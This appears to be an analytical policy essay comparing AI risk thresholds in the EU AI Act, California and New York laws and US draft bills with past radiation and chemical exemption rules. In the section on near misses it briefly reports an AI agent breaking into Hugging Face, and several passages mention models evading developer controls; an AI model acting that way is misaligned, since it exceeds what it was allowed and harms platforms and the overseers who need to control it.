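These conditions depend on the task, not on how often the system fails or how many people it affects. Suppose a program misfiles one job application in 10,000. The same exemption could cover an employer with 50 applicants, who would probably never notice an error, and a recruitment website with 5 million applications, which would misfile about 500.

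A company might also try to split a hiring system into small procedural tasks, much as the NRC feared companies would split up radioactive waste. Draft guidelines from the European Commission would restrict this. According to the law firm Freshfields, a component could stay outside the high-risk category only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. The guidelines also cover AI agents that coordinate their actions.

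The Commission can add a condition if there is solid evidence that other listed systems pose no significant risk, and must delete one if the evidence shows that people need more protection. No change may lower the overall level of protection. The Delaney clause did not give the FDA a similar power to exempt Red No. 3.

### Who checks the exemption

The company that supplies the system decides whether it qualifies. The company must record its reasoning before the system goes on the market and show the record to national authorities if they ask. Under the 1990 radiation policy, by contrast, the NRC would have approved each exemption. The European procedure is faster, but officials might not examine a doubtful claim until something has gone wrong.

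The Act therefore required companies to enter exempted systems in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop this requirement as part of a package to simplify the law. In February 2026, 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals signed a letter asking legislators to keep it. *AI Omnibus* (2026), by EDRi, a digital rights group that signed the letter, cites the Commission's estimate that each company would save about €100. At that rate, 10,000 companies would have saved only €1 million in total.

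The EU's data protection bodies warned that the change would make companies less accountable and tempt them to claim the exemption without good reason, according to Mondaq. The CCBE (2026), which represents European bar associations, noted that the exempted systems could include some used by police and courts.

The critics won on the main point, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, kept the registration requirement and called it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But companies now have to disclose less. The current list of required information, in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, omits the short summary of why the system is not high-risk, which was in the original list in Statewatch's *Annex II*. A company must still name the condition it relies on, so an entry might state that a product performs a narrow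 procedural task without justifying that claim.

This is still more than the NRC had for solid material released from nuclear sites, since it kept no database of those releases. European officials will be able to count exemptions and see whether they cluster in an area such as recruitment, but not add up the risks, because the entries contain no estimates of harm.

The high-risk rules for the listed uses do not apply until 2 December 2027, so it is too early to know how many companies will claim the exemption or whether the public will object to particular claims.

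### Computing power and revenue

General-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, have separate rules. Article 51 of the Act, quoted on ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce any systemic risks. It can contest the presumption by showing what the model can actually do, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. The threshold therefore determines who has to make the first argument, much as Proposition 65 requires a business to prove that an exposure is small.

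Computing power is a convenient measure because developers can estimate it before training begins, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. But it does not measure the harm a model might cause, since two models trained with the same number of operations could have very different abilities and safeguards.

The threshold can also become outdated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ operations within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so. The Delaney clause similarly covered more and more substances as chemists' instruments improved.

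Raising the number would solve only part of the problem. If better training methods cut the computation needed for the same result by a factor of ten, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train would take only 10²⁴. A higher threshold would exclude ordinary models but might also miss dangerous ones that were trained efficiently. Article 51 requires the Commission to take account of better algorithms and hardware when it updates the threshold, but this will require judgement about what models can do, and the threshold was meant to reduce the need for that judgement.

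California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains that the total includes any later training of an existing model. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then refined it with another 2 × 10²⁵, the total would be

9 × 10²⁵ + 2 × 10²⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁶,

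so the developer could not avoid the law by training in two stages.

Both states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says these companies must establish and publish safety protocols from 1 January 2027. New York first defined large developers by computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's revenue figure. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

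Revenue is easy to check, and a revenue threshold spares small companies much of the paperwork, as Proposition 65 does for businesses with nine or fewer employees. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A company that earned $400 million could have lighter duties than one that earned $600 million, even if the smaller company's model were more capable. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework addresses part of this problem. It would also cover developers of very large models that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, whatever their revenue, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

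### Fifty people or $1 billion

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal bill that defines catastrophic risk. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes it as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm would have to come from a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack, or harmful action by the model without meaningful human oversight. Large developers would have to publish plans for managing such risks and hire licensed auditors to check their compliance every six months.

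On 16 October Politico reported on Anthropic's draft bill, which uses the same figures to limit when the government may stop a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* says that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The wording mirrors California laws, including SB 53, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

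These figures describe how bad an event would be, not how likely it is. Suppose evaluators thought a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone kill a million people within a year. The expected toll would be 1,000 deaths, but a judge would still have to decide whether such an unlikely event was "imminent".

Anthropic's AI safety bill would require developers to test their models, submit to independent evaluation and report serious incidents, but the government could not use it to block a model that might kill only a few people. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) goes too far in saying that the government could not regulate such a model. The article also notes that the bill's list of dangers leaves out AI-powered fraud. As with chemicals, harms below the threshold can add up. If 20 models each killed 40 people, 800 people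 would die, but no model would have crossed the 50-person threshold.

The figures would also matter for near misses. In July an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that AI developers use. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that experts saw the break-in as a sign of two dangers, loss of control and cyberattacks. Business Today notes that recent incidents of this kind have not caused mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Because both drafts refer to foreseeable harm, officials could still treat such an incident as evidence of a greater danger, which they could not do if the threshold depended only on damage already done.

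### What companies mean by low risk

AI developers also decide for themselves when a risk is small enough. In the EU, many of them have agreed to follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which explains how to comply with the rules on those models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security. Soares lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories and says that Meta did not sign.

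The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the code's requirements with the 2025 safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers. Under the code, a company may develop, release or use a model only if the model's systemic risks are "deemed acceptable". The company judges whether they are, and the code sets no probability that counts as acceptable. It does require companies to identify risks through a structured process (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Identification*, 2025) and to assign responsibility for managing them.

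When a developer rates a risk "low" or "very low" without giving a probability, outsiders cannot tell whether it means one in 1,000 or one in a million. They also need to know the size of the harm. A one in 1,000 chance of killing 50 people means 0.05 expected deaths, while the same chance of killing a million people means 1,000. A regulator can add the doses from five radioactive products and compare the total with a limit, but cannot do the same with five ratings of "very low".

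One advantage of words is that they do not suggest more precision than the evidence supports. A risk estimate of one in 2.3 million would give a false impression of accuracy. A company could instead publish a range, such as between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and explain its assumptions. Outsiders could then see how uncertain the company was and dispute its reasoning.

The European code also has lighter duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with another model. Companies normally have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is needed to reduce risks, but they need not do so for these models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, adds that such models can skip independent external evaluation. For a model to qualify, the company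 has to show that it is similar to one that already complies with the code, partly by comparing their scores on standard tests.

This rule compares a new risk with one already accepted, so no one has to estimate a probability. The NRC did the same when it compared radiation from exempt waste with radiation from brick houses and flights. The rule saves effort when a developer makes a small change to a model that evaluators have examined thoroughly. But if each new model could be 10% riskier than the last and still count as similar, the risk could almost double after seven models. Companies could prevent this by always comparing new models with one that had passed a full external evaluation, though the comparison still would not account for the growing number of models in use.

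### A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people

A numerical limit on the risk to each person would be easy to state, but it could permit enormous expected losses. Imagine an AI system with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a billion people. If all 8 billion people in the world were equally likely to be among the victims, each person's yearly risk of death would be

1 in a million × (1 billion ÷ 8 billion) = 1.25 in 10 million.

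That is a quarter of the 5 in 10 million that the NRC attributed to 1 mrem, its 1990 criterion for widely distributed consumer products. The expected number of deaths, however, would be

1 in a million × 1 billion = 1,000 a year,

or 2,000 times the 0.5 deaths a year implied by the NRC's limit on collective dose.

The system would meet the collective limit only if its chance of killing a billion people were no more than 1 in 2 billion a year. A limit on total expected deaths suits global risks much better than a limit on individual risk, but in this case nobody could verify that the system met it.

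Even a yearly risk of one in a million would be hard to confirm from experience. If a system causes no disasters in *n* years of operation, a standard statistical rule puts its yearly risk below about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that the risk was below one in a million would therefore take 3 million disaster-free years. A thousand identical copies running at once would reduce the wait to 3,000 years, but only if they failed independently and conditions stayed the same.

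Ten developers with similar systems would raise the yearly chance of disaster to about 1 in 100,000. Regulators would therefore have to tighten the limit for each system as the number of systems grew, or set one limit for all of them together and divide it among the developers. The second approach resembles the rule that the EPA must consider the combined effects of pesticides that harm the body in the same way. A shared limit would be fairer to the public but would force rival companies to compete for a share of the permitted risk.

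### How far the comparison with radiation holds

AI has no equivalent of the rem or of the NRC's estimate of deaths per rem. Nobody knows how many deaths to expect from a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, or whether doubling the computation would double the danger.

Toxicologists and radiation scientists can at least estimate the effects of small doses from those of large ones. AI evaluators can test a model with some of its safeguards removed, but they have no accepted formula to convert the results into a yearly chance of catastrophe in normal use.

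AI risk also has no natural background level to use as a baseline. A developer can compare a new model only with other technologies or earlier models, which may themselves be too dangerous.

AI developers do much of the measuring, which is a fair criticism, but nuclear companies would have done the same under the 1990 policy. The more important difference is that an NRC inspector could have checked the waste with an instrument, while outside evaluators of AI need access to the model and the skill to test it. CNA reports that Anthropic's bill would let developers pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That condition would rule out the most obvious abuse, but a developer could still choose a lenient evaluator, and an evaluator could still go easy on a developer to keep its business.

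The European Commission plans to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate models before they enter the market, which may make the EU less dependent on developers. The Commission expects the new capacity to be operational by 2027.

Regulators can still leave minor uses alone despite these difficulties. Officials don't need a probability to distinguish an AI opponent in a video game from a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. EDRi's letter about the European exemption concerned systems in sensitive areas, not spam filters. The argument from scarce resources may even be stronger for AI than for radioactive waste, because evaluators are needed for a small number of very capable models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a safety organisation, told Soares that European regulators should concentrate on the few companies developing such models instead of waiting for a major incident.

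General-purpose models are hard to exempt because they do not stay in one category of use. The same model might write a shopping list and search for weaknesses in a bank's software. Regulators can exempt the first use, but that gives them no reason to exempt the model. The EU Act therefore applies one set of rules to uses and another to the models themselves.

### Whether states could be stricter about AI

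As with radioactive waste in 1990, much of the argument is about whether federal law should override state law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. Pozza, Scott and White note that New York's RAISE Act conflicts with the administration's wish for a single federal law.

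For three years, the Obernolte-Trahan draft would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI but let them regulate how people use it. This resembles Commissioner Curtiss's 1990 proposal to keep uniform standards for products while letting states decide about waste. The division may be less useful for AI, because a state can control how its hospitals use a model, but that will not protect it from a cyberattack by a model run elsewhere. Broadband Breakfast reports that critics consider development the most important stage for safety. The freeze would at least expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, as would the new duties on developers.

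Anthropic's draft would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and the reporting of critical incidents. Earlier in the year the company had sounded more favourable to the states. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* quotes its statement in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The draft was consistent with this only if it would have been a strong law.

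Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, Trahan and Obernolte's bill already before the House. Anthropic's version gave officials much less power to write new rules or shut down a model in an emergency, though he thought its provisions on auditors were better. The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, concluded that Anthropic was more worried about the government enforcing rules against it than about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone.

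CNA reports that Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Even so, the requirement for a judge's approval does not prove that the company was acting out of self-interest because, as Bullock pointed out, someone who took safety seriously might also want to limit emergency powers that a president could use against a disfavoured company. Companies feared that a federal AI regulator would punish them for political reasons, while campaigners might suspect it of favouring industry, as they suspected the NRC.

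Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the bill in a statement that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said any override of state law should be narrow and come in exchange for a national policy that was generally stronger and broader. He cited the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent.

That precedent supports his critics' case as much as his own. The Atomic Energy Act restricts the states, but it also requires nuclear plants to get a federal licence before they operate, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government would have to persuade a judge that a model posed an imminent danger. Congress also returned some authority over radioactive waste to the states after the NRC's 1990 policy. The 1996 pesticide law, which made the federal standard stricter for most food, is a better example of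 the exchange Cimino described.

Cimino promised to revise the bill so that states would clearly keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said the draft already preserved state laws on whistleblowers, child protection and liability for harm.

Companies have a legitimate interest in avoiding 50 different reporting systems, but Congress does not always have to override the states to make their rules uniform. New York adopted California's revenue threshold on its own. A federal law could also set minimum disclosure standards and let states require more. Because developers release the same models across the country, a safety report written for the strictest state would often meet the other states' requirements. The drawback is that one large state could in effect set national policy, which is one reason companies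 would rather negotiate with Congress.
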